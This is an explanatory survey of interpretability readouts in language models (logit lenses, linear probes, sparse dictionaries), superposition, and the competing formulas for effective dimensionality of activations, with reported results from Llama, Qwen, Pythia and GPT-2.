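# Measuring the Effective Bandwidth of Interpretable Channels in Language Models

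## What does it mean to read a channel inside a language model?

Language models compute with long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, using tools that turn them into something a person can understand, such as a word, a label or a list of topics. Each tool recovers only part of the information the model holds at a given moment. The tool's effective bandwidth is the size of that part, and researchers measure it in several ways that often give different results. These measurements matter because developers want to use such tools to monitor models in use and flag behaviour of concern. A tool that depends on only a few of the model's internal dimensions may miss information in the others.

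Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families short film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and had them complete the sentence "This movie is". They found that the difference between a positive and a negative review lies mostly along a single direction inside the model. These models are tiny by present standards, but the example is easy to analyze and introduces most of the ideas in this section.

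### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive". The model then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector's length, called the model's width or d, stays the same throughout the model. The width is 1,600 in the largest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

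The vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other token positions, so the vector at "movie" can reflect the word "incredible". The other part, the MLP, works on one position at a time. Since layers only add, the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it carries information between layers and does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

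The unembedding comes after the last layer. It is a matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row of d numbers, and its score is the dot product of that row and the final vector, which is computed by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. At the end of the film review, "great" should score higher than "terrible".

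An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Its 1,600 numbers fix a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map, so the activations at "incredible" and "horrible" are two different points. Tigges and colleagues gathered such points for a few dozen adjectives. In the simplest of their five methods, they subtracted the average of the negative points from the average of the positive ones, which gives a direction. An activation's sentiment reading is how far it lies along that direction. The direction mixes many coordinates. Single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get the same outputs.

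### Three families of readout

A readout is any function that maps an activation to something a person or a monitor can use. Most readouts in common use belong to one of three families.

A lens translates an intermediate activation into scores over vocabulary tokens. The oldest, the logit lens, comes from a post by nostalgebraist. It applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the technique's descendants, applies it to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. Lower layers give fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The logit lens often produces nonsense in early layers because they do not yet use the coordinates that the unembedding is suited to. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*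 (2023) adds a learned correction for each layer. The more recent Jacobian lens instead uses the average effect of an activation on the model's present and future outputs.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict one property. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. For example, a linear probe for sentiment returns "positive" for the activation at "incredible". Tigges and colleagues fitted one to adjectives from their template and then ran it on ordinary web text. Its labels matched GPT-4's for 89% of the tokens with the most extreme readings.

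A sparse dictionary is a large learned set of directions, a few of which combine to rebuild each activation. Researchers usually learn one by training a sparse autoencoder, whose encoder assigns each direction a strength, zero for most directions, and whose decoder adds up the directions weighted by these strengths. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a given token. One direction responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, so for a sentence about San Francisco, the dictionary's output might be a short list of numbered directions with that one near the top. The dictionary doesn't name its directions, so people or other models have to.

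### Superposition

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, yet some dictionaries have millions of entries. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. High-dimensional spaces have room for this because, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains, the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

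*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network kept all five and spaced their directions evenly around the plane, 72 degrees apart.

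The pentagon shows why it matters that features are rarely active. If one feature is active at strength 1, the dot products are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the two on the far side. A cut-off at about a third removes the false readings. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, their sum points exactly along the direction of the feature between them. That absent feature then reads 0.62 while the two present features read 0.19 each, so no cut-off can keep the present features and exclude the absent one.

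*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) generalizes this point. A linear readout of feature i returns the sum, over all features j, of feature j's strength times the overlap between readout direction i and storage direction j. Inactive features have strength zero, so the interference comes only from the other active features. Garg and colleagues then asked how wide a model must be to keep the error small for every possible combination of k active features out of m. The width must grow roughly with the square of k if the readouts are linear, but only as about k log(m/k) if the decoding is non-linear.

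That guarantee covers the worst case, and most inputs are easier to read. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that about k log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to succeed on a given input with high probability. Without noise, the condition is d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ), where ε is the largest tolerable error and δ is the chance of failure. For a million features, an error of up to half a feature's full strength, and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,530 dimensions for ten active features, well within Llama-3.1-8B's width, and about 15,300 for a hundred, well beyond it. The formula assumes randomly placed directions and is conservative, so it does not measure the capacity of any real model. Vompa also concludes that a model able to decode non-linearly could pack features more densely than a linear readout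 or a standard sparse autoencoder could separate.

### Four meanings of "bandwidth"

Writers on this subject use "bandwidth" for at least four quantities.

The first sense of "bandwidth" is the width d itself. Elhage and colleagues used the word this way in 2021, when they compared the dimensions of the residual stream to memory that the layers compete for. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) converts width to bits by multiplying 2,560 coordinates by 16 bits each, which gives 40,960 bits, compared with about 15 for one token of text. This figure measures storage capacity, not how much of it the model uses or how much of the content anyone could extract.

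Activations may also spread over far fewer dimensions than the width allows, just as ink on a sheet of paper occupies two dimensions of a three-dimensional room. Several formulas estimate the number of dimensions used, and they can give very different answers for the same data. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which concerns compressed messages for AI agents, distinguishes this number from both width and bits. Its capacity formula multiplies the number of effective coordinates by log₂ B, where B is the number of distinct values each coordinate can take. A vector with 100 effective coordinates and 16 distinct values in each could carry up to 400 bits, whether its width is 1,000 or 10,000. This assumes that every combination of values can occur.

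A third quantity is the number of directions that affect the readout's output. For a linear sentiment probe, this number is one. GPT-2 small, one of the models in the film-review experiments, has 768 dimensions, so an activation could move any distance along the 767 directions perpendicular to the probe's direction without changing the result.

The last quantity is the number of items or bits that a readout recovers at one moment. A label of "positive" or "negative" carries at most one bit. This number can be small even when the readout depends on many directions. For example, the Jacobian lens's vectors may span the whole residual stream, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that relatively few are strongly active at once.

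Inferring one of these numbers from another is risky. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could still pick out phonetic properties from the model's top layers, although they accounted for a negligible share of the variance in the activations. An estimate of spread that weights by variance would barely reflect them.

### Present, readable and used

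Information is present in an activation if some procedure, however complicated, could recover it. It is readable by a tool if that tool recovers it. The model uses the information if removing it would change the model's behaviour.

Readability depends on the readout tool as much as on the activation. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, took an activation from an early training stage of Pythia-1B, at the end of "The keys to the cabinet". The model's unembedding from that stage scored "is" higher than "are", but the unembedding from the end of training, applied to the same activation, scored the correct "are" higher. The early activation therefore already contained the information needed to choose the correct verb.

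Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear tools often succeed because of the model's architecture. Attention and the unembedding both take information from the residual stream through linear maps, so any feature that has to pass through them must take a form that a weighted sum can pick out. To test this, they replaced the unembedding of a small arithmetic model with a non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, so the model was using information that the probe largely missed. In some training runs, the model happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe also worked.

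The reverse case, where a probe finds information that does not reach the output, is more common in the literature. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues showed vision-language models images with questions like "is there a blue sphere?". Probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene, including background objects not mentioned in the question. The two highest output scores retained mainly information that could alter the answer, such as noise in the picture. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe found the right answer with 0.739 accuracy on trials where the model had given a wrong one.

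A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed testing this more directly by deleting the property from the activations and seeing how the model's predictions change. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the controls this test needs. Deleting the same amount of random information should reduce performance less, and putting the property back should recover the lost performance.

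The sentiment direction does well on a test of this kind. When Tigges and colleagues removed it, a model classifying real film reviews lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. But the direction that was best for reading sentiment gave less control over the model's answer than another direction did. The probe's direction and a second one, optimised to change the model's answer, labelled tokens about equally well in GPT-2 small (89% and 86%). In Pythia-1.4b, swapping the readings between positive and negative reviews flipped the verdict in 17% of cases along the probe's direction and 54% along the optimised one.

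A model's use of a channel also varies with the task. *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

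Sentiment also gives a first example of what a narrow readout misses. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events in eight styles, including formal, casual and child-friendly, and compared the activations in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The difference between positive and negative activations, averaged over many events, pointed in almost the same direction in every style. But for a single pair of texts, that shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference. Part of the remainder reflected tone and audience, and adding the tone components back into Llama during generation changed how it wrote but almost always left the sentiment unchanged. A monitor built on the shared direction could correctly label both a formal complaint and a child-friendly one as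 negative, but it would not show that they differed in tone and audience.

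## How is effective dimensionality computed, and why do the measures disagree?

Activations rarely vary by the same amount in every direction. If they have 4,096 coordinates, they may vary strongly along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Researchers compute effective dimensionality with several formulas that weight the slight variations differently, so the results for a single set of activations can range from 2 to more than 900.

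### The spectrum

Nearly all of these formulas start from the same calculation. Researchers collect N activations, stack them as the rows of a matrix with d columns, and subtract each column's average. They then find the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the principal components. The variance along each one is an eigenvalue (λ) of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues in descending order make up the spectrum.

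A singular value decomposition of the activation matrix gives the same directions, each with a singular value (σ) instead of an eigenvalue. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations, so their squares are proportional to the eigenvalues.

The running example is a cloud of points in 1,000 dimensions, with one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 eigenvalues of 1. The total variance is 1,999. One direction accounts for just over half of it, and the other 999 share the rest equally.

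### What each formula weights

The simplest measure is the number of principal components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, computed it for each layer of a range of language models, at thresholds from 50% to 95%. When a spectrum has a long, flat tail, the result depends largely on the threshold. In the running example, which has such a tail, one component is enough for 50%, but 90% takes 801 and 95% takes 901.

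Three other measures need no threshold. They divide each eigenvalue by the total, which gives shares (p) that add up to 1, like probabilities. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, explains all three as entropies. An entropy is high when the shares are even and low when one share dominates. Its exponential is the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy. The formulas are:

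- Effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)
- Participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = 1 / Σp²
- Stable rank = Σλ / λ_max = 1 / p_max

If K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, all three formulas give K. Otherwise, the stable rank is the smallest and the effective rank is the largest. *BenchScope* (2026), which applies the participation ratio to AI benchmark scores, derives part of this ordering from a general inequality between entropies.

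The stable rank depends only on the largest eigenvalue's share of the total variance. In the running example it is 1,999/1,000, or 2.0, and it would still be 2.0 if all the remaining variance lay in one direction instead of 999. Del Giudice considers it too insensitive for most purposes. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) shows that deleting a single column can raise it sharply. For a diagonal matrix with the example's spectrum, deleting the dominant column raises it from 2.0 to 999.

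The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so large ones count for much more than small ones. For one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, it equals 1,999² / (1,000² + 999), or 4.0. Without the 999 small eigenvalues it would be 1. They double the total variance, which quadruples the numerator, but add almost nothing to the denominator. Spreading their variance over a million directions would still give 4.0. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a number of components equal to the participation ratio typically explains 70–80% of the variance. Here four components explain only 50%, so the rule of thumb fails for a spectrum with a heavy tail.

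The effective rank is much more sensitive to the tail. It is the geometric mean of 1/p, with each direction weighted by its share of the variance. In the example, half of the weight falls on a value of about 2 and half on 1,999, so the effective rank is about √(2 × 1,999), or 63. Spreading the tail over a million directions would raise it to about 2,000.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, also interpreted this measure in terms of compression. A product of many independent random vectors has an enormous number of coefficients, most of them negligible. Each extra vector multiplies the number of coefficients needed for an accurate approximation by roughly the effective rank.

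### One name, two spectra

Roy and Vetterli defined the shares with singular values, as σ/Σσ, but their examples apply the formula to covariance-type matrices, whose singular values equal their eigenvalues. Later papers cite them for two different calculations. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular values of the activation matrix. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which correspond to the squares of the activation matrix's singular values.

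Using singular values instead of their squares makes a large difference. In the running example, the singular values are in the ratio 31.6 to 1, so the dominant direction's share falls from 50% to 3% and the effective rank rises from 63 to 927. One paper could report that the activations use 6% of their dimensions and another that they use 93%, and both would be correct about the same data. The version based on singular values is never the smaller one, because taking square roots makes a spectrum more even.

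The participation ratio has the same problem. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) writes it with singular values for one of its matrices, and *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) also puts singular values into the formula, but under a new name. Using singular values gives 531 for the running example instead of 4.0. Other names overlap too. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some authors call the stable rank "effective rank". They use "intrinsic dimension" for the trace of a matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue, which is unrelated to the neighbour-based measure described below.

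| Measure | Running example | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 50% of variance | 1 | The threshold |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | The largest eigenvalue |
| Participation ratio, eigenvalues | 4.0 | The few largest eigenvalues |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 63 | All directions, in proportion to variance |
| Participation ratio, singular values | 531 | Large and small directions, after square roots |
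| Components for 90% of variance | 801 | The threshold and the length of the tail |
| Effective rank, singular values | 927 | Mostly the number of directions in the tail |

None of these numbers is the true dimensionality. A low participation ratio means that a few directions dominate the variance, but the other directions may still carry information.

### Centring and outliers

The running example's spectrum can also result from a mistake. Suppose the activations have variance 1 in each of 1,000 directions, but their mean lies 31.6 units from the origin. If a researcher forgets to subtract the mean, the offset adds 999 to the eigenvalue in one direction. The participation ratio is then 4.0, but the correct value for their spread is 1,000. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that uncentred embeddings give lower values for this reason.

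"Centred" is ambiguous. Subtracting each column's average removes the mean activation, while subtracting each row's average makes every activation's own coordinates average zero but leaves most of a typical offset in place. Chun and colleagues call the two results task dimensionality and neuron dimensionality, and warn that they are generally unequal.

A few very large activations can have a similar effect even after centring. Li and Subramani found that in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components explained 90% or even 95% of the variance. This apparent collapse coincided with huge values in certain coordinates, which reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30–40 in a Llama model without the collapse.

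Rare, very large values in a single coordinate can make the measures disagree. Suppose 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates each have variance 1, and one of them jumps to 8,000 on one token in a thousand while all other tokens stay the same. That coordinate's variance rises to about 64,000, which is 94% of the total. The participation ratio falls from 4,096 to 1.1, and a single component is enough to explain 90% of the variance. The effective rank computed from singular values falls only to about 3,150.

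Researchers can handle outliers in several ways, and each one changes what they measure. Wang and colleagues exclude activations whose norms lie more than five standard deviations from the mean. Researchers can also rescale every coordinate to the same variance, which is equivalent to using the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix. In the example above, rescaling would restore the participation ratio to 4,096, but it makes the result depend on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream.

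### Choice of text and token positions

An effective dimensionality describes a set of activations, so it depends on the model's input. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) treated each text's tokens as a cloud of points and estimated the cloud's intrinsic dimension. The estimates averaged about 8 for scientific writing, 9 for encyclopedic articles and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. These genres ranked in nearly the same order in all the models they tested. They excluded texts shorter than 150 tokens because the estimates were unstable.

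The choice of token positions also matters. Chun and colleagues used the last token of each sentence, while Li and Subramani used the last piece of a target word. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each vocabulary token's activation over many contexts, which removes much of the variation from context. These methods measure different populations, so their results could disagree even with the same formula and model.

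### Too few samples, and too much noise

After centring, 1,000 activations span at most 999 dimensions, no matter how many the model uses. The sample estimate of the participation ratio is too low even when the ratio is well below that limit.

The size of the error is easiest to derive for isotropic data, which has variance 1 in each of d directions. One can compute the participation ratio from lengths and dot products alone, by squaring the average squared length and dividing by the average squared dot product over all pairs of activations. The average squared length is about d, so the numerator is about d². In the denominator, two different activations have a squared dot product of about d on average, but an activation paired with itself gives about d². One pair in N is a self-pair, so the average is about d + d²/N, and

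participation ratio ≈ d² / (d + d²/N) = dN / (d + N).

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the estimate is 804, about a fifth of the true value. With ten times as many samples as dimensions, the estimate would still be only 91% of the true value.

Chun and colleagues derive a more general law. The reciprocal of the measured participation ratio is approximately 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of recorded neurons and γ the true value. The 1/Q term matters in brain recordings, which capture a small sample of neurons, but drops out for a language model because every coordinate is available. The error is then small when γ is far below P. For example, a true value of 100 would be measured as about 91 with 1,000 inputs. The law assumes that activations have similar lengths, so it is unreliable when there are large outliers.

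Their correction removes the cause of the error by averaging only over products of distinct samples, leaving out the self-pairs and similar coincidences that centring introduces. In the isotropic case, the denominator then becomes d, which gives the correct result, d²/d = d. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased.

The method was tested on synthetic data with a known dimensionality of 50, on four sets of brain recordings, and on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates. The Llama data were 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low in every layer, although it rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as the sample shrank. The true value for Llama is unknown, so this test shows that the corrected estimate is stable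 but not that it is accurate. The method also assumes independent samples, and neighbouring tokens from one document are not independent. A million tokens from a few hundred documents may be equivalent to far fewer than a million independent samples.

This correction applies only to the participation ratio. For the effective rank, Del Giudice recommends shrinkage methods, which adjust the eigenvalues before any formula is applied. Sampling makes large eigenvalues too large and small ones too small, and shrinkage moves them closer together.

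Noise instead raises the estimate. Suppose the true signal has variance 1 in each of ten directions of a 1,000-dimensional space, and measurement noise adds variance 0.01 in every direction. The participation ratio rises from 10 to 39, and the effective rank computed from eigenvalues rises from 10 to 194. *Through the Looking Glass* describes this problem for activations averaged over a limited number of contexts. The noise variance differed by a factor of 700 between training runs of the same kind of model, so comparing uncorrected values across runs would have been misleading.

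*Through the Looking Glass* solves this by splitting the contexts into two halves, averaging each half separately, and computing the participation ratio from the covariance between the halves. Both halves share the true signal, while their errors are independent and tend to cancel. Chun and colleagues use the same idea when they have two recordings of each input.

### Curved data and nearest neighbours

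Spectral measures describe how far a set of points extends along straight axes. If the points lie on a curve, the result can be far higher than the number of variables needed to describe them. Suppose t runs evenly from 0 to 360 degrees, and each value of t gives a point at (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 500t, sin 500t). Only t varies, so the points form a one-dimensional loop. But every coordinate has a variance of one half and no two coordinates are correlated, so the spectrum has 1,000 equal eigenvalues. The participation ratio, effective rank and stable rank are therefore all 1,000. The loop bends in so many directions that no flat space with fewer than 1,000 dimensions contains it.

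Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which points can vary locally, which is one for this loop. The most common estimator is TwoNN, which *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced. It works as follows:

1. For each point, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
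3. Sort the ratios, and estimate F(μ), the fraction of points with a ratio of at most μ.
4. Plot −ln(1 − F(μ)) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

This works because, on an m-dimensional surface, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^m. If the density is roughly constant as far as the second neighbour, it cancels out of the ratio, and the fraction of points with a ratio of at most μ is F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−m). The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/m), which is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred, so high dimensions are hard to tell apart.

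TwoNN's reliance on very short distances is also a weakness, because noise scatters points in every direction, and at short distances this scatter can outweigh the shape of the data. Chun and colleagues added noise to points on a curved surface built from random sine waves, and TwoNN greatly overestimated the surface's dimension. Their corrected participation ratio, applied only to points inside a small ball, approached the right answer as the ball shrank. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and shows how the estimate changes with scale.

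Without noise, TwoNN can instead underestimate the dimension, and Hadfield notes that it tends to do so on synthetic data. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) proposes an alternative, L2N2. Before using it, researchers fit its constants to simulated data with the same number of samples as the dataset they are measuring.

Even a perfect estimate of intrinsic dimension would differ from the spectral measures. For Hadfield's example of 1,000 points in a plane, TwoNN returns 1.94 and the participation ratio from singular values returns 1.51, because the points fill the plane locally but spread further in one direction than in the other. Curvature can make the gap much larger. Pedashenko and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of a text have about 60 linear dimensions but only about 10 local ones. The figure of 60 is an indirect estimate, based on the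 number of components whose explained variance correlated best with intrinsic dimension. Still, the distinction matters for linear readouts because they may need many directions to capture a property that varies along a single curved path.

### Comparing two subspaces

Two sets of activations can have the same effective dimensionality but occupy entirely different directions. Principal angles measure how much two subspaces overlap. According to *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (2012), Camille Jordan introduced them in 1875.

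The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on. *Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling* (2008) gives the usual way to compute all the angles at once. If the columns of S are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of T do the same for the other, the singular values of SᵀT are the cosines of the angles. For example, two planes that share one line and tilt 60 degrees apart around it have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees, with cosines of 1 and 0.5.

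The result does not depend on which vectors describe each subspace. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) recommends the largest angle as a measure of distance, but that can be too strict for measuring overlap. Two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 99 directions may still have a largest angle of 90 degrees. The average squared cosine is a better summary, and would be 0.99 in that case. It also has a simple baseline: two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of k/d, which is 0.024 for 100 dimensions out of 4,096.

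### What a paper needs to report

Wang and colleagues come close to a good model. They give their formula, centring, outlier rule, layer and dataset, and they checked that 10 million activations were enough for a stable spectrum. For a reader to compare one paper's number with another's, a paper should state:

- the exact formula, and whether it uses singular values or eigenvalues
- how it centred or rescaled the activations, and which outliers it removed
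- the model, layer, texts and token positions
- the width, the number of activations, the number of separate documents they came from, and any correction for sampling or noise
- for nearest-neighbour estimates, which neighbours it used
- for subspace comparisons, the size of each subspace, all the principal angles and the random baseline
- the full spectrum, from which readers can compute every spectral measure themselves

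## How many dimensions do a model's activations occupy?

Published estimates of how many dimensions activations occupy range from about 10 to more than 3,600 in models whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The highest estimates come from measuring how widely the activations of many tokens spread along straight axes. The lowest come from measuring how activations vary locally, or from samples in which one enormous activation outweighs all the others. The estimates can all be correct because they mostly describe different things.

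### Spread across millions of tokens

Wang and colleagues compared the residual stream after a layer with the updates that the layer's attention and MLP add to it. For each kind of vector, they collected 10 million examples, removed the rare ones with extreme norms, subtracted the mean, and computed the effective rank from the singular values.

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream had an effective rank of 3,611, or 88% of the width. MLP outputs were similar, at around 90%, but attention outputs reached only 2,506, or 61%. The gap between the residual stream and attention outputs was about as large a quarter of the way through the model (3,664 versus 2,351) and three quarters of the way through (3,634 versus 2,654). Sampling error is negligible at this scale, since the attention measurement had a standard deviation of 0.4 dimensions across five separate samples of 10 million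 tokens.

The table gives effective ranks from the middle layers of other models. They were measured on SlimPajama, a mixed English dataset, unless the row lists other text.

| Model | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 434 | 594 | 662 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2,560 | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |
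| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |

Attention outputs always occupy fewer dimensions than MLP outputs, but the residual stream is less consistent. In Qwen3-4B it occupies only 39% of the width, less than the attention output. In Qwen3-8B it falls from 77% on Chinese text to 49% on code. The model and the formula are the same, so this difference comes from the data. A few very large coordinates, like those Li and Subramani found in Qwen2.5, could also lower the Qwen figures.

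Effective rank describes variance, and a direction with little variance might be useless to the model. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how many directions the model needs. They replaced the activations at one site in Llama-3.1-8B with their projection onto the n strongest directions and recorded the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the next token. They then calculated

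fraction of loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with n directions) / (loss with zeros − original loss),

where "loss with zeros" is the loss after setting the activations to zero. Recovering 99% took 96.9% of the dimensions for the residual stream, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 39.1% for attention outputs. In a 4,096-dimensional space, that is about 3,970, 3,900 and 1,600 dimensions.

These percentages are not quite comparable. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything that earlier layers computed, while setting one attention output to zero leaves the rest of the stream intact. The remaining 1% is therefore probably a much larger error for the residual stream, which makes it more striking that the stream still needs nearly all its dimensions. However, the test adds directions in order of variance rather than importance. If one essential direction ranked 3,900th, the test would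 return at least 3,900 even if the model could do without most of the directions before it. The result therefore shows only that some directions with very little variance matter to the model.

### Why attention outputs are narrower

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, each producing 128 numbers, so together they produce 4,096. A matrix called the output projection then turns these numbers into the update that the layer adds to the residual stream.

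An output direction can have little variance because the heads' combined output varies little there or because the matrix shrinks it. If Z is the heads' combined output, W the output projection and e a direction of length 1 in the residual stream, the variance of the attention output along e is

squared length of We × variance of Z along the direction of We.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the heads' output and the output projection matrix each contribute to the variance along each principal direction of the attention output. The variance mainly followed that of the heads' output among the strongest directions, while most of the decline among the weakest came from the matrix. The output projection therefore compresses a signal that already varies more in some directions than in others.

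In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank to overlap between heads. Each head can write to at most 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so 32 heads can fill all 4,096 only if none of their subspaces overlap. For example, two heads that each write to a plane in a four-dimensional space cover only three dimensions if the planes share a line. This fits the finding about the output projection, because each head has its own block of that matrix, and if two blocks write in similar directions, the matrix as a whole must be weak in others.

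A low-dimensional attention output doesn't make the residual stream low-dimensional, because it is only one of many vectors added to the stream. But it does affect interpretability tools such as sparse dictionaries, which tend to have many unused features when trained on attention outputs.

### One spectrum, several answers

Wang and colleagues' figures would have been much lower if they had squared the singular values. They don't report squared figures, but an invented spectrum can show how large the difference could be. In this spectrum, the k-th largest singular value in a 4,096-dimensional space is proportional to k^(−0.38). Without squaring, the effective rank is about 3,610, almost the same as for Llama's residual stream. The smallest singular value is 4% of the largest, which is consistent with their finding that all of the residual stream's singular values exceed 1% of the maximum.

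The effective rank of this spectrum, computed from squared singular values, is about 1,570. The participation ratio is about 290. Half of the variance lies in the first 360 components, but reaching 90% takes about 2,800.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports participation ratios for 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The method removes the direction of the token the model is about to predict, finds the strongest remaining directions of variation across a set of prompts, and computes their participation ratio. This ratio did not rise with the model's width, and the preprint concludes that this part of the spectrum is not high-rank. But that conclusion depends on the choice of measure, because wider models could use thousands more weak directions without changing the participation ratio much.

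### Intrinsic dimension across layers

Nearest-neighbour estimates give far lower numbers. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applied the TwoNN estimator to the layers of transformers, including models for images and proteins. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) extended this work to five language models, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They took 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a large mixed dataset, and kept only the activation at each sequence's last token. They estimated the intrinsic dimension from 10,000 activations at a time, using the version of TwoNN that includes more distant neighbours.

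The estimated number of dimensions was on the order of 10. In four of the models, the estimates rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another, usually smaller, peak near the final layer. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the same texts, the estimates stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, the main peak grew during training. They used the same estimator throughout, so these differences reflect the text and what the model had learned.

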